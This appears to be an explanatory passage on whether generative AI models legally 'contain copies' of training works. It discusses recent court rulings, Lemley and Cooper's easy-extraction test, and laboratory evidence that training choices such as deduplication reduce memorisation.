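Courts have begun to ask whether a model contains copies of the works it trained on. In November 2025, a court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while a British court found in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to decide that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they find this outcome unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented defendants in some of these disputes, including Stability AI, but had no clients as of July 2026.) If courts apply the same test to image generators, a 92% memorisation ratio on 1,000 small pictures is weak evidence of whether Stable Diffusion contains a particular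 photograph. A low average rate is also inconclusive, because a particular photograph may still be easy to extract. If one prompt returns the photograph in 10 of 500 attempts, a user has an even chance of getting it within 35 attempts.

Laboratory results are more useful for judging what the developer could have done to reduce copying. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann had earlier argued that the amount a model memorises results from choices made in training. The experiments support this, since removing duplicates, varying captions and training for fewer passes all reduced copying. The experiments can show that a precaution was available and likely to help, but not how many copies it would have prevented in a particular public model.
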